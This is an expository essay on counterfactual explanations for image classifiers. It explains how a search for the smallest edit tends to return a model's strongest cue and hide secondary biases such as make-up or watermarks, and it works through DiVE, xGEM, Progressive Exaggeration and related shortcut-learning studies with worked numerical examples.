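# Trivial and non-trivial explanations: how a model's strongest cue can hide its other biases

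## Counterfactual explanations and the two meanings of "trivial"

A smile classifier is a model that estimates how likely it is that the person in a photograph of a face is smiling. A developer can ask for a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered version of the photograph that changes the model's output. Comparing it with the original reveals a feature the model uses. Suppose the developer starts with a photograph of an unsmiling woman and gets two altered versions. In one, her mouth has widened into a smile. In the other, her mouth is unchanged, but her skin is paler or she is wearing lipstick. Both versions change the model's output from "not smiling" to "smiling", so both are correct explanations. But the developer already knew, or at least hoped, that the classifier responds to smiles, so only the change in skin or make-up points to a problem that should be fixed.

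Researchers call the widened smile a trivial explanation and the changed skin or make-up a non-trivial one. But they use "trivial" in two senses, which match only as long as the classifier mostly works as its developer intended.

### Classifiers, shortcuts and CelebA

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. With two classes, the model usually computes a single score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number, and converts it to a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. The predicted class normally changes when the probability crosses 0.5, so an edit to a picture can raise the score a lot without changing the class.

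The model learns what should raise the score from labelled examples, not written rules, so it can pick up any feature that helps to predict the labels. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall well-known cases in which one model recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, another recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a third detected pneumonia from markers that differed between hospitals. Ordinary accuracy figures tend not to reveal shortcuts, because the test pictures usually contain the same ones as the training pictures.

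Much of the research on trivial explanations uses CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled with forty yes/no attributes such as "Smiling", "Male" and "Eyeglasses". A researcher can train a classifier on one attribute and use the other thirty-nine to check what else the classifier has learned.

Classifiers of celebrity faces also pick up other attributes. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) changed one characteristic of a face at a time and found several that affected a smile classifier's predictions. Skin colour is a real example. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) ranks the attributes that influence a CelebA classifier of attractiveness, and pale skin pushes its predictions most strongly towards "attractive", while baldness pushes them most strongly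 away.

### What makes a good counterfactual

The obvious way to build a counterfactual is to adjust an image's pixels until the model's prediction changes. Delzer and Bender explain that this often produces an adversarial example, where a barely visible disturbance that can resemble random noise is enough to change the prediction. Such an image doesn't show which concepts the model relies on.

Most methods therefore use a generative model, a second model trained to produce realistic pictures from a compressed code. Each coordinate of the code is a latent factor. Ideally, one latent factor controls hair colour and another the width of the smile, but real codes rarely separate features this cleanly. The method changes the code, the generative model turns the new code into a face, and the classifier scores that face. Because every candidate comes from a model of faces, the changes tend to be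 ones a person can see and name.

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, take four demands on counterfactuals from earlier work and illustrate them with the smile classifier:

- A *valid* explanation changes the model's prediction, for instance by adding sunglasses that confuse the classifier.
- A *proximal* explanation still looks like the original. Rotating the photograph by ninety degrees changes only one thing about it, but the result is too far from the original to count.
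- A *sparse* explanation changes as few attributes as possible. It adds the sunglasses and leaves out the hat and the beard.
- A *diverse* set of explanations changes different attributes: sunglasses in one, a beard in another, a scarf in a third. Several brands of sunglasses would not do.

A widened smile can be valid, proximal and sparse all at once. Diversity requires something besides the smile only when the method returns several explanations, and even then the smile can be one of them. A trivial explanation can therefore meet the usual standards, so Rodríguez and colleagues had to add non-triviality as a requirement. They call an explanation "valuable" when it is valid, proximal, sparse and non-trivial.

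### The complaint against xGEM and Progressive Exaggeration

Rodríguez and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV, aimed their complaint at two earlier methods.

The older of them is xGEM, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, built around a search through the latent code. The method encodes the original picture x as a code z and then adjusts z in small steps to reduce the sum

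distance(x, G(z)) + λ · loss(f(G(z)), target class)

Here G is the generative model, f is the classifier, and λ sets how much the change of class matters relative to staying close to the original. The explanation is the picture at which the label switches.

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019; ICLR 2020), Singla, Pollack and colleagues train one generator for each classifier instead of running a search for each picture. The generator takes a face and a desired classifier output, and alters the face so that the classifier gives roughly that output. Raising the desired output in steps from 0 to 1 produces a series of pictures in which, for example, a smile gradually appears. Training penalises the generator for producing unrealistic faces, for missing the desired output, and for failing to recover the original face when the change is reversed.

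According to Rodríguez and colleagues, both methods tend to alter only the attribute that the developer meant to classify. Their side-by-side pictures are consistent with this claim. To raise the probability of "smiling", every method in the comparison added a smile, including the basic version of their own method, DiVE, which needs an extra mechanism to avoid doing so. They also write that xGEM does not constrain its explanation to resemble the input, which seems to conflict with the distance term in the sum above. A fairer criticism might be that the constraint is too weak in practice.

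This difficulty had come up before 2021. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with a classifier that sorts CelebA faces into young and old. The image editor had its own young/old control, and a search over all the controls would probably have ended in what the paper calls the "degenerate case", where the editor simply ages the face. The experiment was therefore limited to the other attributes.

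Even so, "trivial" is too harsh a word for some of the explanations the two methods produce, because a developer would learn something from them. Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond, one on all the available faces with either colour and the other on a skewed set in which every black-haired person was a man and every blond person a woman. They then used an oracle, here a separate model that classifies gender, to compare each original image with its explanation. The gender had changed in 17% of cases for the ordinary classifier and in 43% for the skewed one. Among blond women, the figures were about 5% and about 50%. The skewed classifier's explanations also changed the background more than the hair.

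Singla and colleagues ran a similar test on smiles, training a classifier on data in which all the smiling faces were male. When the explanations removed a smile, gender changed in 35% of them, compared with 8% for a classifier trained on balanced data. When they added a smile, the gap was much smaller, 12% compared with 7%. I would read these numbers more cautiously than the hair-colour ones.

Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator on the classifier's own training data. If all the smiling people in that data are men, the generator may make smiling faces male regardless of which features the classifier uses. xGEM uses one generator for all the classifiers it compares, so differences between their explanations can't come from the generator.

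In the smile test, the gender changed along with the smile, so the pictures were neither purely trivial nor purely non-trivial. Singla and colleagues asked online workers whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing in the biased classifier's pictures, and the workers chose "smile and gender" 12.5% of the time. This low figure may not mean that the workers failed to notice the bias, since Singla and colleagues point out that the oracle had detected it at roughly the same rate. They also concede that the changes were subtle and much easier to see beside the unbiased classifier's pictures, which a developer would not normally have.

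### Target attribute and dominant feature

An explanation is trivial in one sense if it changes only the target attribute, which is what the developer meant the model to detect. It is trivial in another sense if it changes the dominant feature, the feature whose change moves the model's output most.

A toy formula helps to separate them. Let a smile classifier's score be

s = a·m + b·w + c

where m measures how much the mouth is smiling and w how bold a watermark in the corner of the picture is, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and b are positive. The target attribute is m, whatever the values of a and b, because the label "smiling" is about mouths. The dominant feature depends on what the model learned. It is m if a is larger than b, and w if b is larger than a.

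Delzer and Bender built a real model of this sort. They put a watermark in the bottom right corner of CelebA faces and made it bolder in most of the smiling pictures and fainter in most of the others. They then drew heat maps of how much each region contributed to the classifier's output. A bold watermark pushed strongly towards "smiling", and in some pictures the shape of the mouth seemed not to matter. In one picture of an unsmiling person, the mouth counted towards "not smiling", as it should, while the bold watermark pushed towards "smiling". The dominant feature can therefore vary from picture to picture, and a claim about a model's dominant feature usually describes an average across pictures.

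The table crosses the two distinctions, with an example for each combination.

| | The edit changes the dominant feature | The edit changes a secondary feature |
|---|---|---|
| **The edit changes the target attribute** | The model responds mostly to the mouth. The smile widens. | The model responds mostly to a watermark and a little to the mouth. The smile widens. |
| **The edit leaves the target attribute alone** | The model responds mostly to a watermark. The watermark gets bolder and the mouth stays the same. | The model responds mostly to the mouth and a little to make-up. Lipstick appears and the mouth stays the same. |

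For the model that responds mostly to the mouth, the widened smile is trivial in both senses and the lipstick is non-trivial in both. For the watermark model, the two senses conflict. The bolder watermark changes the dominant feature, but it is also the most important thing the developer could find out. The widened smile changes a secondary feature, but it could leave the developer believing the model works.

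Rodríguez and colleagues define triviality by the target attribute, but DiVE avoids trivial explanations by holding fixed the latent factors that most influence the classifier. Their reason is that these factors are "likely to be related to the main attribute used by the classifier". Treating them as a stand-in for the target attribute is sensible for an ordinary smile classifier but fails for the watermark model, where holding the most influential factors fixed could hide the watermark and leave the mouth free to change. The alternative is to hold the target attribute itself fixed, but then somebody has to tell the method which changes count as a change of smile.

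For some labels, even the target attribute is hard to locate. A smile is visible in the mouth, but "attractive", the label in the experiment that ranked pale skin first, doesn't correspond to any one part of the face, so it is not obvious what an explanation would have to leave unchanged to count as non-trivial.

### When a trivial explanation is useful

Delzer and Bender call an explanation that turns the mouth into a smile "true" and one that makes the watermark bolder "false". Their terms are a useful corrective to "trivial", because a change to the feature that really defines the class can be a sign that the model follows a valid strategy, and somebody who does not yet trust the model may want that sign.

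In a medical example, Singla and colleagues applied Progressive Exaggeration to a classifier of cardiomegaly, an abnormal enlargement of the heart, using a dataset of 224,000 chest X-rays. They generated diseased versions of healthy X-rays and healthy versions of diseased ones, and measured the heart in each with a separate model. Heart size rose with the classifier's output, and the originals differed from their altered versions by a statistically significant amount in both directions. Heart size defines the disease, but the method was not given this information. If the classifier mostly uses heart size, the explanation is trivial in both senses, and a physician might reasonably find it reassuring.

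Trivial explanations can also teach people who don't know what the class looks like. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that takes pictures of two bird species and looks for the fewest regions it can copy from one to the other to change a classifier's answer. For a Crested Auklet and a Red Faced Cormorant, it picked out the beak. An ornithologist would learn nothing from that, but people learning to tell the species apart did better when they saw such explanations alongside the example pictures.

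As a check on a model, though, a trivial explanation can only confirm that the intended feature has some effect. In the toy formula, if widening the smile flips the prediction, then a is greater than zero, but b, the weight on the watermark, is still unknown.

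## Why the search for a small change returns the strongest cue

Most counterfactual methods, like xGEM, are designed to change the model's output while staying close to the original. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) give a general version of the sum to be minimised, which they credit to Wachter and colleagues. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) express the same idea with a constraint, looking for the image nearest the original among the realistic images on the other side of the decision boundary.

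The target attribute doesn't appear in either version. The search favours the feature that moves the score most per unit of distance added. For a smile classifier that mostly works, that feature is part of the smile.

### A smile classifier with four features

Suppose a classifier computes the score

s = 3·mouth + 2·teeth + 1·lipstick + 0.5·hair + constant

where the four features measure how far the mouth turns up, how much of the teeth is visible, how bold the lipstick is and how light the hair is. A photograph has a score of −2, so an edit has to add 2 points to reach the boundary.

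If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest edit moves only the mouth, by 2/3. Adding 0.1 to the lipstick raises the score by 0.1, but adding 0.1 to the mouth raises it by 0.3. Replacing a lipstick change with a mouth change that has the same effect on the score therefore makes the edit smaller, and the same is true of changes to teeth and hair.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, gives a different edit. Because the changes are squared, one large change adds more to the distance than several small ones with the same total, so all four features change in proportion to their weights. Each feature changes by 2 × weight / 14.25, where 14.25 is the sum of the squared weights.

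| Feature | Weight | Change needed if it moves alone | Change in the smallest Euclidean edit | Points added by that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 3 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.26 |
| Teeth | 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Hair | 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The Euclidean edit also changes the lipstick and the hair, but a viewer would mostly see a smile. The mouth and teeth account for 91% of the increase in the score. Each feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its weight, so lipstick, with a third of the mouth's weight, adds a ninth as much.

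Simplifying an explanation can remove even these traces. Mothilal and colleagues add a step that undoes small changes as long as the prediction holds. Suppose a Euclidean search overshoots the boundary by 1 point, so that the edit adds 3 points in all. Undoing the lipstick and hair changes subtracts about 0.26 points, so the prediction holds and the smile is the only change left.

Bender and colleagues also object to minimal changes. They argue that if a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", an explanation that clearly changes the mouth is easier to understand than one that makes faint changes to unrelated pixels. They are right that it is easier to understand, but in this example changing the mouth is also the trivial explanation.

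Which feature is "strongest" depends on the units of distance as well as on the classifier. Mothilal and colleagues divide each change in a numerical feature by a measure of how much that feature varies in the training data, so a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies widely. In the four-feature example, lipstick would come first only if the distance weighted changes to the mouth more than three times, and changes to the teeth more than twice, as heavily as changes to lipstick. Someone would have to choose those weights, and they would know which to choose only if they already knew which features make up the smile.

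There may also be no lipstick explanation. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, lipstick can add at most 1 point, and the photograph is still classified as "not smiling". The classifier is still biased, because lipstick would change the prediction for a face that started 0.5 points below the boundary.

### Asking for several different explanations

A penalty on distance disfavors secondary features even when a method must return several different explanations, because those features need larger edits. In the example, the two smallest single-feature edits are a change of 0.67 in mouth and a change of 1.0 in teeth. They change different coordinates, so they count as diverse, but both show the person starting to smile. A method that bars both has to change lipstick by 2.0 or hair by 4.0.

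According to Bender and colleagues, several well-known image methods get variety only by running the search again with a different random seed. In the four-feature example, a search that minimises the summed changes would find the same widened mouth each time. Real networks have more than one local solution, but repeated runs can still give poor results. When Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten counterfactuals per person on a dataset of bail applicants, most of those from random restarts were duplicates or failed to change the prediction.

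The DiCE method searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and rewards distance between them. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². DiCE subtracts this reward from a total that includes half the counterfactuals' average distance from the original, and looks for the set with the lowest result.

The search may have to choose between two pairs of candidates, mouth with teeth and mouth with lipstick, where every candidate just reaches the boundary. It picks the pair with the lower total. If distance is the sum of the changes, the totals are −0.44 and −0.26, so it picks the pair of smiles. DiCE instead averages the changes over the features, which divides every distance here by four. The totals become −0.40 and −0.47, so it picks the pair with lipstick. With the same classifier and pictures, whether the set reveals the lipstick therefore depends on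 a scaling choice unrelated to smiles.

Diverse counterfactuals do sometimes expose a bias. According to DiCE's counterfactuals for one person in the bail data, the model would have recommended bail if the person had been Caucasian, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony. Race was one of only five features in the data, so a varied set could reach it quickly. With faces, the search can vary the smile in many more ways before it changes anything else.

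Mothilal and colleagues also let users hold features fixed, and expect them to fix the ones a person can't change. This suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but someone checking the model for racial bias would lose the explanation they need if they fixed race.

### Heat maps and ranked lists

Heat maps and lists of important features can also hide secondary features, even though they don't search for a smallest change. In the example, a list of the top two features would contain mouth and teeth, which have 77% of the total weight, and leave out both biases. A heat map scaled so that the mouth is brightest would show lipstick at a third of full brightness and hair at a sixth.

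A bias spread over many features is even easier to miss. Suppose hair in the example is replaced with twenty features that differ between men and women, such as eyebrow thickness, each with a weight of 0.5. Their weights add up to 10, more than three times the mouth's weight, but none of them would rank in the top three. Changing all twenty by 0.2 would flip the prediction, but those changes add up to 4.0, so a search for the smallest total change would still return the mouth. If a generative model had one latent factor that changed all twenty together, the same bias would be the dominant feature. The ranking therefore depends on how somebody divided the face into features as well as on what the classifier learned.

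Redundant features can hide one another completely. Let a classifier's score be

s = 4·max(lipstick, eyeshadow) − 2

where max takes the larger of the two values. A face with both at 1 scores 2. Erasing the lipstick leaves the score at 2, and so does erasing the eyeshadow, but erasing both brings it down to −2. A method that changes one feature at a time would give each an influence of zero, although make-up alone decides the prediction.

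With s = 2·lipstick + 2·eyeshadow − 1, erasing either the lipstick or the eyeshadow lowers the score s from 3 to 1. A method would detect this drop only if it measured the score, not just the predicted class.

Some methods look for patterns across many heat maps. Delzer and Bender tested one called SpRAy, which clusters the heat maps of many pictures to find the different strategies a classifier uses. It worked poorly when the features were complex, or when very few pictures broke the link between shortcut and label.

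### When the model never learned the feature

In all these examples, the classifier uses the secondary feature but the explanation leaves it out. A strong cue can also crowd out a weaker one earlier, by keeping the network from learning it during training. An explanation that omits such a feature is correct, but the developer may still need to know that the network didn't learn it, because it could be the target attribute. For example, a classifier might learn a watermark and never learn the mouth.

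Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns rather than complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed how extreme this bias can be, using artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. They called a feature simpler if it took fewer straight pieces to draw the boundary between the classes. After training, they shuffled features across examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling the one simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference, even when there were 249 of them.

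Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of those designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. On other artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time rather than complex ones that were always right. When they removed the simple feature from their artificial data, the networks learned the complex ones, so the networks had enough capacity and data to do so.

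*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes that a strong cue can keep a network from learning weaker ones by shrinking the gradient of the loss. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for a smiling face with score s is log(1 + e^(−s)). The size of this loss's slope, 1/(1 + e^s), determines how strongly the face pushes the score up during training. At a score of 0, the push is 0.5. Once the mouth has brought the score to 4, the network already classifies the face correctly and the push is only about 0.018, so the network learns very little from that face about teeth or lipstick.

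Under the paper's formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The proof covers two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, in a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores so that examples keep contributing to training after the network has classified them correctly. On CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender. A version of the penalty with four settings to tune reached 91.6% on average and 83.2% on the worst-performing combination.

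Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) later found, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, that a network can learn a feature and barely use it. They trained networks to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on pictures where the background always matched the type of bird. On test pictures that included mismatched backgrounds, accuracy for the worst group was 38.4%. On birds against plain grey, it was 94%, close to the 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The networks had already been trained on a large general image collection, which may explain some of their ability to recognize birds.

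Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without that head start, on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. They fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features, and it could often recover the complex half of the picture, even when the network itself got every picture in the worst group wrong. Recovery was poor when the simple cue matched the label perfectly and the complex half showed a car or truck. Shah and colleagues had used that combination, so the two sets of results are compatible.

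How often real classifiers fail to learn a feature at all is harder to say. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the demonstrations of extreme bias used partly artificial pictures, because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition and is easier to pin down there. Other work suggests that the answer depends on the data:

- Noise matters. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut.
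- So does the ease of extracting a feature, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call availability. They made pictures in which the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class. A standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide.
- More data can help. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once there are enough examples for the better predictions to justify the added complexity. Their experiments on partly artificial data followed this pattern.
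- Time in training may not help. In the simplified problem that *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses, the shortcut competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it.

Counterfactuals rarely show a feature that the network has learned but hardly uses, because they depend on the model's output. Kirichenko and colleagues brought such features into use by retraining only a network's last layer, so a modest update could also activate a bias that an earlier check could not detect.

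### Can people find a shortcut nobody has told them about?

Even when a secondary feature appears in an explanation, someone still has to notice it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in models and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a person who didn't know what to look for.

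The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The training pictures for one class had an added hospital tag, pattern of stripes or blurred background, which a model could use as a shortcut to recognize that class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to clean pictures from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For normal models trained for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

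When a hand X-ray contained the tag, heat maps of the shortcut model highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means identical images, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the normal model relied on it. The blurred background was much harder to detect, with similarities to the ideal map of only 0.13 to 0.35 across all three datasets.

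Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models on X-rays without the tag, since a developer who doesn't suspect tags may never inspect an X-ray that has one. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer would normally have no clean model for comparison, and the difference wouldn't point to a tag that wasn't in the image.

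The paper also reports a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much the model used named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

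| Median rating of the shortcut model | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the model. The explanations weren't useless, though, because the median rating fell from 4 to 3 with each of them, and they report those results as statistically significant. For the influential training pictures, we can't infer much about shortcuts from the drop, since unwarned participants also gave the normal model a 3. Only the concept scores lowered the rating to 2, and only for participants who had received a warning. Concept scores also require somebody to name the concept first.

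*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) contests the negative conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts, and according to its full title, some types may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps and other explanations, but none of them were counterfactuals. A counterfactual method could add a hospital tag to a clean X-ray if its generative model could draw one. The planted tag was also strong enough to switch most predictions by itself, so a search for a small change would likely use it. A tag with only a little influence would be in the same position as the lipstick, except that the developer wouldn't know to look for it.

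## Masking the most influential latent factors

DiVE, a method by Rodríguez and colleagues, is designed to find secondary features, such as the lipstick in the four-feature example, without requiring anyone to specify which features make up a smile. It measures how strongly each latent factor influences the classifier and prevents some of its explanations from changing the most influential factors.

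### Learning a code for faces

DiVE's generative model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Rodríguez and colleagues use colour pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, and the encoder reduces each picture's 49,152 numbers to 128 latent factors. It outputs a mean and a variance for each factor, and the code z is a random draw from the resulting distribution.

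Training an ordinary VAE reduces the reconstruction error and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at the same time. The reconstruction error is how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's probability distribution for each picture is from the prior, a fixed bell-shaped distribution.

Neither quantity requires a latent factor to control something a person would recognise, such as hair colour. A code is "disentangled" if each factor does control one such feature, and DiVE needs a code that comes close to this. It therefore uses the β-TCVAE, a type of VAE that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, designed for the purpose. They showed that the KL divergence, averaged over the training pictures, is a sum of three terms:

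I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁)·q(z₂)·…·q(z₁₂₈) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes across the whole training set, q(zⱼ) is the distribution of one factor, and p is the prior. The first term, I(x; z), measures how much information a code contains about which picture it came from. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero when the factors are statistically independent. The last term compares each factor separately with the prior. If two factors were each on half the time and off the other half, and they always matched, their total correlation would be log 2, or about 0.69.

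The β-TCVAE multiplies the total correlation by a weight β and leaves the other two terms unchanged. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), Chen and colleagues tried different weights on all three terms and got their best results by raising only the weight on total correlation. They acknowledged a lack of strong prior evidence that independent factors are also disentangled, but in their own experiments they found a strong relation between independence and disentanglement.

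Rodríguez and colleagues also change how the VAE measures reconstruction error. They feed the original image and its reconstruction to another, already trained network and compare the resulting internal activations instead of the pixels. They use no attribute labels, and they keep the VAE fixed after training.

DiVE's VAE can learn from different images than the classifier, which is an advantage over Progressive Exaggeration. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the VAE could still pick up a bias from its own data.

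### Searching for several edits at once

To explain a prediction, DiVE encodes the picture x as z and looks for n edits to the code, ε₁ to εₙ. The decoder D turns each edited code into a picture, x̃ᵢ = D(z + εᵢ). The search minimises

L = Σᵢ L_CF(εᵢ) + λ · Σᵢ L_prox(εᵢ) + α · L_div(ε₁, …, εₙ)

where λ and α set the importance of the proximity and diversity losses. The counterfactual loss measures how far the classifier's output f(x̃) is from the desired probability ỹ:

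L_CF = −[ ỹ · log f(x̃) + (1 − ỹ) · log(1 − f(x̃)) ]

When the desired probability is 1, this is −log f(x̃). It falls from 2.13 when the probability of "smiling" is 0.119, the starting point in the four-feature example, to 0.69 when the probability is 0.5.

The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign at the front. Without it, minimising the loss would make the unsmiling woman look even less like a smiler to the classifier. The pseudocode in Rodríguez and colleagues' supplement adds the gradient of the loss at each step, which would maximise the loss. The two errors cancel out for the counterfactual loss, but adding the gradient would also push the picture away from the original and make the edits more alike. A correct implementation restores the minus sign and subtracts the gradient.

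The proximity loss is

L_prox = ‖x − x̃‖₁ + γ · ‖ε‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first part keeps the picture close to the original. The second part, with weight γ, keeps the number of altered latent factors small.

The diversity loss compares the directions of the edits:

L_div = √( Σ_{i≠j} cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) )

The cosine is 1 if two edits change the same factors in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no factors. A mouth edit paired with a teeth edit therefore counts as just as diverse as one paired with a lipstick edit, and the proximity loss then favours the two smiles. Rodríguez and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a smile may take up several latent factors.

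The search begins with small random edits and adjusts them for at most 20 steps, stopping early if the classifier's output gets close enough to the target. Rodríguez and colleagues chose this limit because 20 steps were enough to find more than 90% of the counterfactuals. Each step requires the gradient of the classifier's output, so DiVE can't explain a model that a developer can only query for labels.

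### Ranking the factors

To decide which factors to mask, DiVE computes an average Fisher information matrix:

F = E_images E_codes E_classes [ ∇log p(y|z) · ∇log p(y|z)ᵀ ]

The expectations E average over the pictures, the codes that the encoder might draw for each picture, and the two classes, with each class weighted by the probability the classifier gives it. The gradient ∇log p(y|z) is a column of 128 slopes, one for each latent factor. Multiplying it by its transpose gives a 128-by-128 table in which the entry for factors j and k is the product of their slopes.

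With only two classes, the formula becomes much simpler. Let s be the classifier's score, p the probability of "smiling", and g the gradient of s with respect to the latent factors. Since p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), the slopes of the two log-probabilities are

∇log p = (1 − p) · g  and  ∇log(1 − p) = −p · g

Weighting each product by the probability of its class gives

p · (1 − p)² · ggᵀ + (1 − p) · p² · ggᵀ = p(1 − p) · ggᵀ

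because (1 − p) + p = 1. The matrix is therefore

F = E[ p(1 − p) · ggᵀ ]

Its diagonal contains each factor's squared slope, multiplied by p(1 − p) and averaged. DiVE uses these values to measure influence.

Suppose the code has four factors, one for each feature in the earlier example. The gradient is then (3, 2, 1, 0.5), and a score of −2 gives p = 0.119 and p(1 − p) = 0.105. The diagonal is 0.945 for the mouth, 0.420 for the teeth, 0.105 for the lipstick and 0.026 for the hair, so DiVE would rank the two parts of the smile highest.

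The previous example also showed that the strongest feature depends on the units used to measure change. A VAE reduces this problem because training pulls every factor towards the same prior, which gives the factors roughly comparable scales. But those scales still depend on how common a change is in the training pictures, which need not match how large the change looks to a person.

The factor p(1 − p) gives pictures less weight when the classifier is sure about them. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so a face at 0.5 has about 25 times as much weight as one at 0.99. This can change the ranking. For example, a classifier's score might depend only on sunglasses for 90% of faces, all with a probability of 0.99, and only on the mouth for the other 10%, all at 0.5. If both slopes are 3, the diagonal value is 0.9 × 0.0099 × 9, or 0.08, for sunglasses and 0.1 × 0.25 ×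 9, or 0.225, for the mouth. The mouth's value is almost three times as large, although sunglasses affect the score for nine times as many faces.

That weighting makes sense for measuring how much a tiny edit changes the probability, since the change is almost zero for a confidently classified face. But a counterfactual often has to move such a face across the decision boundary, so the weighting is less suitable for choosing what to mask.

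### Two versions of the mask

DiVE-Fisher is the version of Rodríguez and colleagues' method that uses this ranking. It sorts the latent factors by their diagonal values and splits the list into n equal chunks, where n is the number of explanations. The main text and the supplement describe different ways of using the chunks.

In the main text, each explanation gets one chunk and can change only the factors in it. In the supplement, the formula for the mask is

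εᵢⱼ = 0 if factor j is in chunk i; otherwise εᵢⱼ is free

so each explanation can change everything except its own chunk. The wording around the formula fits this version too, since it describes masking the top chunk as the way to get the least obvious explanations.

With two explanations, the versions give the same pair in the opposite order. With more than two, they can give very different results. The table shows four explanations for the four-feature example, assuming that the search minimizes the total change in the code and leaving out the diversity loss.

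| Explanation | Main text: smallest edit | Supplement: smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mouth, by 0.67 | Teeth, by 1.00 |
| 2 | Teeth, by 1.00 | Mouth, by 0.67 |
| 3 | Lipstick, by 2.00 | Mouth, by 0.67 |
| 4 | Hair, by 4.00 | Mouth, by 0.67 |

The main text's mask yields two explanations that do not change the smile. The supplement's mask yields none, because the explanation that cannot change the mouth can still change the teeth, and every other explanation can change the mouth. The diversity loss would push the last three explanations apart, but if the latent code has many smile factors, they could differ only in how they change the smile.

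With 128 factors and eight explanations, seven explanations exclude the 16 most influential factors under the main text's mask, but only one does under the supplement's. The main text's mask better fits the goal Rodríguez and colleagues state, which is to prevent changes to the most influential factors. It isn't clear from the paper alone which mask produced the published results, so anyone repeating the experiments would need to look for it in the released code.

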